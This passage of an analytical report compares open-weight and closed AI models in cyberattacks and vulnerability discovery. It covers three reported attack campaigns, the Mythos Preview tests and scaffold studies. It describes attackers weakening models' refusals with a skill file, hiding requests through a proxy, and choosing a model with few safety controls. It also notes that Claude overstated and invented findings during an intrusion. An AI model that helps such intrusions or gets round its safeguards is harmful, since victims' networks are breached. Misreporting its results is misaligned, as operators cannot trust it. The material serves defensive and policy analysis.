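| Espionage, September 2025 | Claude, a closed model on its developer's servers | Directed the steps, wrote code, interpreted results, sorted stolen data | Standard tools scanned networks and tested passwords, and a custom framework tracked progress |
| FortiGate, January and February 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek, apparently both hosted | Wrote scripts, drew up plans, analysed victims' networks | Scripts tried common passwords, and standard tools scanned networks and collected credentials |
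| Hermes Agent, May 2026 | DeepSeek, on its developer's servers | Chose targets, found published attack code, judged the results | A search service listed devices, and downloaded programs tested them |

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

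The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source network-testing programs that security professionals use, and it wrote little malware of its own. Its custom work went into a framework built around MCP servers, which gave Claude access to a browser, remote command lines and code analysis. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, lists the security tools and the access to Claude Code as separate resources that the group obtained. Anthropic concludes that attackers' abilities increasingly come from coordinating widely available tools rather than inventing new ones.

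The estimate of 80 to 90% covers carrying out the attacks but not building the framework, which needed people who understood both agents and intrusion. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group could have connected the same tools to another model, but the tools would have been of little use if that model could not direct a long operation. Anthropic suspects that other leading models would behave similarly, but it can observe only how people use Claude. Its account does not compare Claude with another model in the same framework, so it does not show how much the campaign depended on Claude's weights.

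Using a hosted model also exposed the group, because its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts and notified victims as it traced the operation. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the attack would have been visible mainly on the victims' networks.

### The FortiGate break-ins and attack toolkits

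The attacker in Amazon's investigation was much less skilled. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group gained access to more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. The owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. Amazon saw no use of flaws in the firewalls themselves.

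AI contributed mainly by writing software and plans. The attacker had so many scripts that Amazon would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. Many of the scripts were crude and broke in unusual conditions, but a finished script can try passwords on thousands of devices without a model. After getting into a network, the attacker asked AI services for step-by-step plans. Their commands were technically accurate, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker could rarely adapt and usually moved on to an easier victim.

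AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, which it did not name. Later reports named DeepSeek and Claude and described a custom MCP server called ARXON, which had a larger role than the library server in the example above. According to Assured (2026), ARXON took information about victims' networks, queried the models for attack plans and used the answers to direct other tools. CyberInsider reports that a companion program processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries, though this is not a count of successful break-ins.

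ARXON worked with models from two developers, so the attacker did not depend on abilities that only one developer's model had. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but the reports describe both models as commercial services. The attacker's scripts were simple and did not need to be robust, so an open-weight model on private hardware could probably have written similar ones.

The attacker also had access to ready-made toolkits. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* lists the open-source framework HexStrike among the software from an earlier phase of the campaign, in December 2025. The security company Team Cymru linked the attacker to another toolkit, CyberStrikeAI, whose developer advertises more than 100 security tools, predefined agent roles and a skills library.

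Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the CyberStrikeAI toolkit was running at an internet address Amazon had connected with the campaign, and that traffic went from that address to FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker used the toolkit to carry out the attacks, but this evidence shows only that the attacker probably had it, not which break-ins it helped with, if any. Team Cymru last saw the toolkit at that address on 30 January, more than two weeks before Amazon's last record of the attacker using the address.

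CyberStrikeAI's developer published the toolkit in November 2025. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw it running at 21 IP addresses, mostly in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Some of these may belong to people testing their own systems, which is the toolkit's stated purpose. Team Cymru does not report which models these installations used, so the count does not measure the use of open weights. Another of the developer's tools, which looks for a common type of software weakness, works with Kimi, DeepSeek or GPT.

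### An attacker who tried several models

Unit 42's case is the closest of the three to an open copy of a hosted product. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, a free framework from Nous Research, and sent it instructions through Telegram. An open-source MCP server let the agent search for devices connected to the internet. The attacker had also written two skill files. A third, which came with the framework, was meant to weaken models' refusals.

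In a session from 7 May 2026, the researchers found only one instruction from the attacker, the initial task. DeepSeek looked for systems with a known flaw, downloaded published attack code and tried it. When this failed, it compared ten product families, chose a more widely used one and tried again. All of its attempts failed because the systems it found lacked the settings the attack code required.

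Unit 42 credits the agent with doing in minutes targeting work that would take hundreds of hours manually, which seems generous. In the larger search, DeepSeek sampled about 100 addresses, checked about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions of the software. Unit 42 also considers that the attack only narrowly failed, since systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. But choosing suitable targets was part of the agent's job, and here it did not find one.

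The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. These attacks used different flaws, so they are not a fair comparison between a person and the agent. AI may also have helped prepare them. The attacker had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folders where the attack programs were under development, but Unit 42 recovered no record of what Codex did there.

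The agent's poor judgement also exposed the operation. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the attacker's main folder instead of a separate one. Anyone who found the address, including Unit 42, could then read passwords for AI services, target lists and records of the agent's sessions. No tool had malfunctioned, and a more careful model or a stricter scaffold might have prevented the mistake.

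The attacker had also set up Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, with four Chinese model families (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax), but used it for only two sessions. The attacker connected Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy that obscured where the requests came from. The surviving Claude Code records contain little more than connection tests. Unit 42 infers that the attacker settled on DeepSeek because it had few safety controls and the American providers' safeguards were an obstacle.

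OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker. Neither measure could stop Hermes Agent from using DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account too, but anyone with enough hardware can run one of DeepSeek's published models and keep the same agent, skills and tools.

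## Claude Mythos Preview against small open models

The attacker in Unit 42's case gave an agent a software flaw that was already public. Finding a new one takes more skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit large numbers of new flaws. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. AISLE, a security start-up, replied that small open-weight models could recognise the same flaws and that the real advantage came from the software around the model.

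### Anthropic's claim

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse software, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers counted thousands more that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Security contractors checked 198 of these reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret.

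Mythos improved most at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. They had not trained it specifically for this work, and they attribute the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic used the same simple scaffold as in its earlier searches for vulnerabilities:

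1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. Claude ranked each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Separate copies of Claude Code, each assigned a different file, worked down the list. A one-paragraph prompt asked them to find a vulnerability. They could read the code, run the program and test their ideas.
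4. A final Mythos agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos searched hundreds of files over several hours and found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service. It then wrote an exploit that gave full control of the server, with no human help after the initial request. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

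### AISLE's test with the code already isolated

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the "moat", or lasting competitive advantage, is the system and not the model. Anthropic's scaffold resembled those AISLE and others had already built, and AISLE had got its best results with models from other companies.

Fort tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the two flaws Anthropic had described in most detail. For the FreeBSD flaw, he extracted the function that contained it, explained what the function did and which values came from the network, and asked each model to assess its security. Each model got one prompt and could not use tools or run anything. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

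The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and the results were mixed. Fort gave gpt-oss-120b an A+ for reconstructing the whole problem and proposing a fix close to the real one. Qwen3 32B described the code as robust and got an F.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test prompted by a reader, who had shown gpt-oss-20b the corrected FreeBSD function and found that the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort tested the flawed and corrected versions three times each.

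| Model | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Called the corrected code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |

Four of the six models flagged the corrected code in most runs. Three of them gave the same verdict every time, whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the flawed version is weak evidence that they can detect it.

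False positives matter more in a search than in a test. The six models together flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the corrected code in 12 of 18. At those rates, a scan of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would produce about 667 reports, and a reviewer would still have to read two-thirds of the code. The false positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected function looks almost identical to the flawed one. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false reports for the one real flaw.

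Fort took these errors as further evidence for his view, since a good system would filter them out. He acknowledged that his prompts contained hints and that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

AISLE and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities and can use models from different companies, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos, while Anthropic benefits if they believe they do. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who called Mythos marketing hype, cited AISLE's research as his main evidence and is an adviser to the company.

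### What isolating the code leaves out

Mythos had to find the flawed function among hundreds of files, while Fort's models received it directly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's task to finding a "needle with two pieces of straw" instead of a needle in a haystack. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also told the models to consider the kind of arithmetic that the flaw depended on.

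Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much the isolation had helped. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs per flaw with each of five models: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Given the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, no model fully identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the problem in two of eight runs.

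Isolating the code helped closed models as well as open ones. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Qwen recognised it in seven of eight. Results on the OpenBSD function also improved, though Gemini still missed the flaw in all eight runs.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models more support. They tested six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos or that public records linked to it. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with the right file, tools for reading the code, and a second stage that checked its findings. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the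 result is a poor guide to newer Claude models.

Kimi K2's results show the effect of isolating the function most clearly. It flagged the flaw every time in Fort's tests when given only the FreeBSD function, but it missed the flaw in all three attempts when given the files that contained the function. It submitted more candidates overall than either of the other models. The prompts also differed, so isolation may not explain the whole change. But the file-level failures suggest that much of the difficulty lies in choosing among many plausible candidates, even after someone has found the right file.

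### AISLE's scanner for whole codebases

Fort replied that isolating the code is the scaffold's job. Anthropic's scaffold also narrows the search by ranking files and assigning one to each agent. A week after the announcement, Fort's *System Over Model* presented nano-analyzer, a free scanner that examines every file in a codebase.

The scanner is a single Python program of about 1,700 lines. For each file, a model first writes a short security briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters it. In a second request, the model looks for vulnerabilities using the briefing and examples of common types. In further requests, it tries to reject each finding, and in a final one it decides whether to keep it. The model can search the rest of the code for particular words but can't run programs or choose what to examine next.

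Fort first tried it on the complete file containing the FreeBSD flaw. gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and never reported it in three runs on the corrected file. gpt-oss-20b found it in two of three runs and no longer flagged the corrected file, which it had wrongly flagged every time when given a single prompt. Qwen3 32B found the flaw only once. The extra steps made the smaller gpt-oss model much more useful without changing its weights, though three runs are too few to measure its error rate.

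Fort then scanned all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. He ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some of these were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be about 26 years old. The model requests for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total.

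This answers much of the objection. Nobody told the scanner which file to examine, and it still found real mistakes in heavily reviewed code at a very low cost. The result also shows that thorough coverage can make up for some weakness in the model.

The evidence for open weights is less direct. The full scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, and Fort tested the open-weight models only on files already known to contain flaws. They did well on the 26-year-old flaw, which both gpt-oss models found in every run, so they could probably have done the full scan too. But Fort does not report where the FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of findings, and a reviewer who stops after the first 40 could miss it. He also wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published that flaw, which may have influenced the prompts.

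He did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner did not try to write exploits. Its low cost also excludes the review of its findings by people and coding assistants.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISLE study that used a similar scanner, tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in four passes each. AISLE's own system had originally found all 95. A finding counted only if a stronger model judged that it gave the correct cause and consequence.

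| Model | Weights | Found, of 95 (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 52 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Open | 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 40 |

The best open-weight model came within three vulnerabilities of the best closed one. The number of passes mattered more than most other choices. For each model, four passes found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one. Combining one pass from each of the top four models found 68 on average, compared with 65 from four passes of the best model alone.

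But the researchers told the scanner which files to analyse, so the study did not test whether it could search a whole codebase. The study also left out the strongest closed models and used only vulnerabilities that an AI scanner had already found. In programs written in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the median model found only 31% of the vulnerabilities. Simecek and colleagues suspect that evidence for these flaws is often spread across many parts of the program, beyond the files the model receives.

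In June 2026 AISLE went further and said it matched Mythos at discovering vulnerabilities, though not at writing exploits. In a forum reply, Fort cited a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AISLE ranked above Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of officially recorded discoveries. Such totals depend on how long each company has searched, how much it has spent and how quickly maintainers record its reports. They reflect each company's output, so they are weak evidence of which model would find more with the same scaffold and budget.

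### Changing the model in a fixed scaffold

AISLE could not run that comparison itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, notes that external researchers had no access to Mythos. The tests that put Mythos and other models in the same scaffold came from Anthropic, its partners and researchers who worked with it.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied vulnerabilities that a software maker has patched but that remain on devices without the update. An attacker can skip most of the search for such a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, but must still trigger the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Anthropic's researchers tested several Claude models with their safeguards switched off. Each model had the same simple scaffold, mainly a command line and a text editor, and three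 attempts at every task.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: trigger the flaw (18 patches) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: write a working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: trigger the flaw (21 patches) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: gain full control from an ordinary account | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos but could rarely exploit them. In Firefox, Mythos wrote exploits for 8 of the 14 flaws it triggered (57%), while Opus 4.8 did so for 2 of 11 (18%). Mythos also triggered flaws more reliably, succeeding in all 50 attempts on seven Firefox flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

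The Windows tests had no source code, so the models worked from the compiled program and an automatic reconstruction of its code. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 produced most of the pieces of an exploit but could not join them. Mythos' eight complete exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

Since the scaffold stayed the same, the differences come from the models. A more elaborate scaffold might have helped Opus 4.8 finish, given how close it came on Windows. The experiment included no open-weight models and no models from other developers, so it shows that the weights matter at this stage but doesn't measure how far behind open-weight models were.

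*ExploitBench* (2026), a test by outside researchers, showed the same pattern across developers. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for each stage between a crash and full control of V8. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos gained full control with 21 of the flaws in the standard scaffold. No other model did so in that scaffold, though one succeeded with two flaws in a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the records to the benchmark's creators, who checked the results.

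The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models in the same scaffold found a fair number of the same flaws. These models often explained well why a flaw mattered, but stopped before showing that anyone could exploit it. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and test whether it worked. Cloudflare gives no scores and does not name the other models, but its account matches the results of the controlled tests.

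### A clear gain in exploits, an unclear one in discovery

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, partly because they used scores from an early version of Mythos weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

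Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it examined practical results. Among 21 large organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by then the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale.

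Results varied widely between projects. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Several AI scanners had already examined that code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than they were. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos. The essay also cites the security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos and judged it substantially better than earlier models at finding candidate flaws, especially from source code. Neither project's result is conclusive, because curl is smaller than a browser and had been searched more thoroughly.

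Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. In practice, Mythos may improve discovery mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Both depend partly on its skill with exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### The work that needed the stronger model

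A scaffold can cover more of a codebase than a single agent can. Cloudflare's engineers first asked an ordinary coding agent to search a repository and estimated that one session could usefully cover about 0.1% of 100,000 lines of code. They then built a scaffold that ran around 50 agents at a time, each looking for one type of flaw in one area. This division of labour doesn't require closed weights, although running so many agents takes a lot of computing.

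A scaffold can also do much of the filtering. In Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a second agent tries to disprove every finding, and ordinary software checks that the files it cites exist. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed this stage. The company added findings from another scanner, removed duplicates and misdirected reports with a different model's help, and sent 7,245 to its engineers. It also published the 450-line skill file that the scaffold grew from. Cloudflare says it uses whichever leading model is best at the time, so its figures do not show how well the same process would work with small open-weight models.

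Recognising a flaw depends on both the scaffold and the model. Small open-weight models can identify a fairly simple flaw once software has narrowed down what they examine, and running them repeatedly catches some of the flaws they miss. They are much less reliable when the evidence is subtle or spread across a large program. Better scaffolds may reduce this weakness, but no published test shows a small model finding the OpenBSD flaw without a strong hint.

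Combining flaws into a working exploit needed the stronger model. Other models had the same tools, the same budget and often the patch, but rarely produced one. The models Fort tested could discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he never had them build or run an exploit.

Fort considers exploits less relevant because defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. But an attacker needs a working exploit, and can skip the search for flaws by studying a published patch. A skilled attacker could use cheap open-weight models to search for flaws and write the exploits by hand. Someone without those skills depends much more on the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

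The AISLE tests used mostly small models, so they did not establish how a large open-weight model would compare with a leading closed one in the same search. The open-source scaffold IronCurtain makes that comparison possible.

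## Open and closed models in the same open-source bug-finding scaffold

In late April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced that Mythos had found the flaw in OpenBSD's networking code, Niels Provos published results from IronCurtain, his free scaffold for finding vulnerabilities. Provos, a security researcher formerly at Google, had added the flawed code in November 1998. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes vulnerability discovery as "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". AISLE had argued something similar, mostly from tests in which it told small models where to look. Provos instead let a large open-weight model direct a whole investigation and run the code it was examining.

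### How IronCurtain works

A user points IronCurtain at a file or a larger part of a program and describes the task in a sentence. The software then works as a state machine, a set of stages with fixed rules about which can follow which. The IronCurtain website describes the stages:

1. An analysis agent maps the code, recording which functions exist and which call which. It gives no opinion on whether anything is wrong.
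2. A coordinating agent, the orchestrator, reads a written journal of the investigation, chooses the next stage and writes instructions for it. It never reads the source code.
3. Other agents design, build and check a test program that will run the suspect code. A separate model reviews the design and rejects vague ones.
4. A discovery agent uses the test program to check a particular suspicion and records any errors.
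5. A triage agent reproduces each finding independently, checks whether an outsider could reach the flaw, and looks for duplicates in public records.
6. A final agent writes the report, which a person approves or sends back.

Every working stage returns to the orchestrator, so an investigation may repeat the middle stages many times. It can also end with a verdict of no exploitable vulnerability.

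Agents can add to the journal but not rewrite it. Each agent starts with an empty context and reads the journal and other saved files to find out what has happened. An investigation can therefore continue much longer than a single conversation, but anything an agent doesn't record may be lost to the other agents.

IronCurtain also requires agents to test every suspected flaw by running code. A model that only reads code can easily report a flaw that doesn't exist, as several of AISLE's models did when they flagged a function that was already correct. A test program that triggers an error is much better evidence. Some of these programs isolate a single function and run it millions of times a second, while others build the whole project, which takes longer but shows whether the flaw matters in practice.

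In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) explains that each stage must end with a verdict from a fixed list, so a model can't finish early by reporting that the code looks fine. The software also limits how often a stage can repeat and alerts a person when the work stalls. Weaker models are more likely to need these rules than strong ones, which might keep going without them.

### Provos's runs with Claude and GLM-5.1

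The workflow found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Provos describes two of these investigations and his first test on the OpenBSD flaw.

| Code examined | Model in IronCurtain | Result | Further help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD networking code | Sonnet 4.6 | Identified the 27-year-old flaw but could not test it | Provos guided Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to trigger it |
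| Media framework | Opus 4.6 | Found a new flaw and confirmed it in part of the program | Human guidance to confirm it in the full program |
| Another widely used library | GLM-5.1 | Found a new flaw, 18 years old, and confirmed it | Provos assessed its severity with Opus 4.7 |

The OpenBSD test is weak evidence of whether the workflow can discover bugs, because Provos already knew about the flaw and pointed the workflow at the right code. The test was mainly useful for showing what the scaffold lacked. The agent could not start an OpenBSD system inside its container, so it read the code instead. Provos then improved the prompts and the journal, and added simpler kinds of test program that don't need a complete system.

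For the third investigation, Provos used a gateway to redirect the scaffold's requests from Claude to GLM-5.1 and left the rest of the software unchanged. GLM-5.1 carried out the discovery from start to finish without manual steering. However, it examined different code than Claude had, so the two investigations do not show which model is better. Provos later reported that he had also reproduced the OpenBSD finding with GLM-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. He does not give a success rate for any of them.

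GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens across its five runs to reach a conclusion, compared with about 10 million for a Claude run on a moderately sized codebase. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Z.ai, GLM-5.1's developer, charged $1.40 per million tokens read, with a lower price for text its servers had recently processed, and $4.40 per million written. At the full reading price, 27 million tokens would cost about $38, so the longer runs offset most of the saving from cheaper tokens.

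Provos ran GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers throughout. The model is too large for a laptop, but anyone can run it on a rented machine with several graphics processors. Provos also tried a small version of Qwen 3.5 trained to imitate a larger model, but it could not run the workflow.

Provos assessed the severity of the library flaw by working interactively with Opus 4.7, which he considered stronger than GLM-5.1 for analysis of that depth. He does not report trying GLM-5.1 for this step, so his account doesn't show whether it would have failed. His choice is consistent with the Mythos tests, in which models differed more at exploiting flaws than at recognising them.

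### Iozzo's test on compiled code

In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo tested five open-weight models and Opus 4.7 on the same flaw, with ten runs per test. The harder tests used compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Compiling removes most of the names and comments that help a reader understand a program.

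In plain Claude Code, GLM-5.1 matched Opus, but the other four open-weight models missed the flaw in compiled form. Iozzo then gave the models an improved scaffold with a new skill file. With it, three of those four found the flaw in both compiled versions, and the fourth, DeepSeek's model, found it in one. He concluded that a good scaffold closes most of the gap.

Ten runs give only a rough measure of a model's success rate. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Chance might therefore explain an improvement in one model, but it is unlikely to explain improvements in all four.

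The new skill file raises a more serious doubt, because it closely described the class of bug that the models were looking for. Since the experiment included only one bug, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from being better at finding bugs in general and how much came from the hint. A stronger test would use a skill file written before anyone chose the bugs, cover several classes of bug, and include programs with the bugs fixed to measure false alarms.

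A hint is still useful if it applies to other programs. Many flaws repeat a known kind of mistake, and an expert can describe each kind once. Someone without that expertise can then download the descriptions and have a model check for each kind in turn. If weaker models can use these descriptions, some of the apparent advantage of closed weights comes from knowledge that a text file could supply.

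### Expertise written down once

A larger experiment that doesn't depend on a single flaw supports this idea. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used DeepSec, an open-source vulnerability scanner from the web company Vercel. DeepSec selects suspicious files with simple pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, and has the same model recheck each finding. The target was a real program whose flaws were not public at the time.

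The researchers ran four models with a minimal prompt that only asked for vulnerabilities, and again with DeepSec's longer, engineered prompt, which included a table of vulnerability types, a severity guide and advice on avoiding false alarms. The results table shows the average number of confirmed security findings over two runs and the share of reports that the researchers could not confirm.

| Model | Findings, minimal prompt | Findings, engineered prompt | Unconfirmed reports, minimal to engineered (%) | Cost per run, minimal to engineered |
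|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0 to 6.5 | $99.70 to $108.20 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4 to 11.2 | $6.40 to $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3 to 28.4 | $13.30 to $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3 to 20.8 | $0.12 to $0.22 |

GLM-5.1 trailed GPT-5.5 by 49.5 findings with the minimal prompt and by 15 with the engineered one. Switching to the engineered prompt added 41 findings for GLM-5.1 but only 6.5 for GPT-5.5, so the interaction between model and scaffold was strongly negative.

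GLM-5.1 improved, but each run cost more than five times as much, and the share of unconfirmed reports doubled. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that weaker models give shallow reviews and stop early when given only a minimal prompt. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model to keep looking. Gemma, the smallest of the four models, gained only eight findings from the same advice, so written guidance did not fully make up for its weaknesses.

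GLM-5.1's average fell from 71.5 findings to 42 when the scaffold included an automatically generated map of how the program's functions connect. Only Gemma did better with the map than with the engineered prompt alone. These figures are approximate because each setting was run only twice, but they give little support to the idea that adding more to a scaffold improves it.

The same study tested 24 combinations of model and agent software with the engineered prompt. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had the most confirmed security findings, averaging 121 per run, compared with 105.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.5 for Opus 5. Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion weights, averaged 96. Provos's small Qwen model had failed in IronCurtain months earlier, but Qwen 3.8 is newer, and DeepSec requires less of the model because it does not have to build a test program for every suspected bug.

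These rankings cover finding flaws in one web program, and the scanner did not require the models to write exploits. OpenAI's models ran inside Codex and Anthropic's inside Claude Code, while most of the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent, so the inner agent differed as well as the model. The models also tended to overstate severity. Still, the result shows that open-weight models running in public software can find as many real flaws as some leading closed models. No single combination found more than about 60% of the 265 confirmed flaws in two runs, so using several models would help more than choosing the best one.

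Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* gives a somewhat different ranking on the company's DeepSec benchmark. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model, roughly level with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and ahead of Opus 4.8, but Vercel considered GPT-5.6 Sol much stronger than Kimi K3.

In tests outside security, weaker models also benefited from written expertise. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that human-selected skill files raised scores by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skill files outscored the larger Opus 4.5 without them, 27.7% to 22.0%.

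In the earlier version, skill files worsened results on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. The worst results came when a model could already do the task and the file gave conflicting advice. A user also needs the right file. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had to choose from 34,000 skills. Their performance fell substantially as the choice became harder, and was close to performance without skills when the collection lacked the files made for the task. Iozzo's models did not have to find the relevant description because they already had it.

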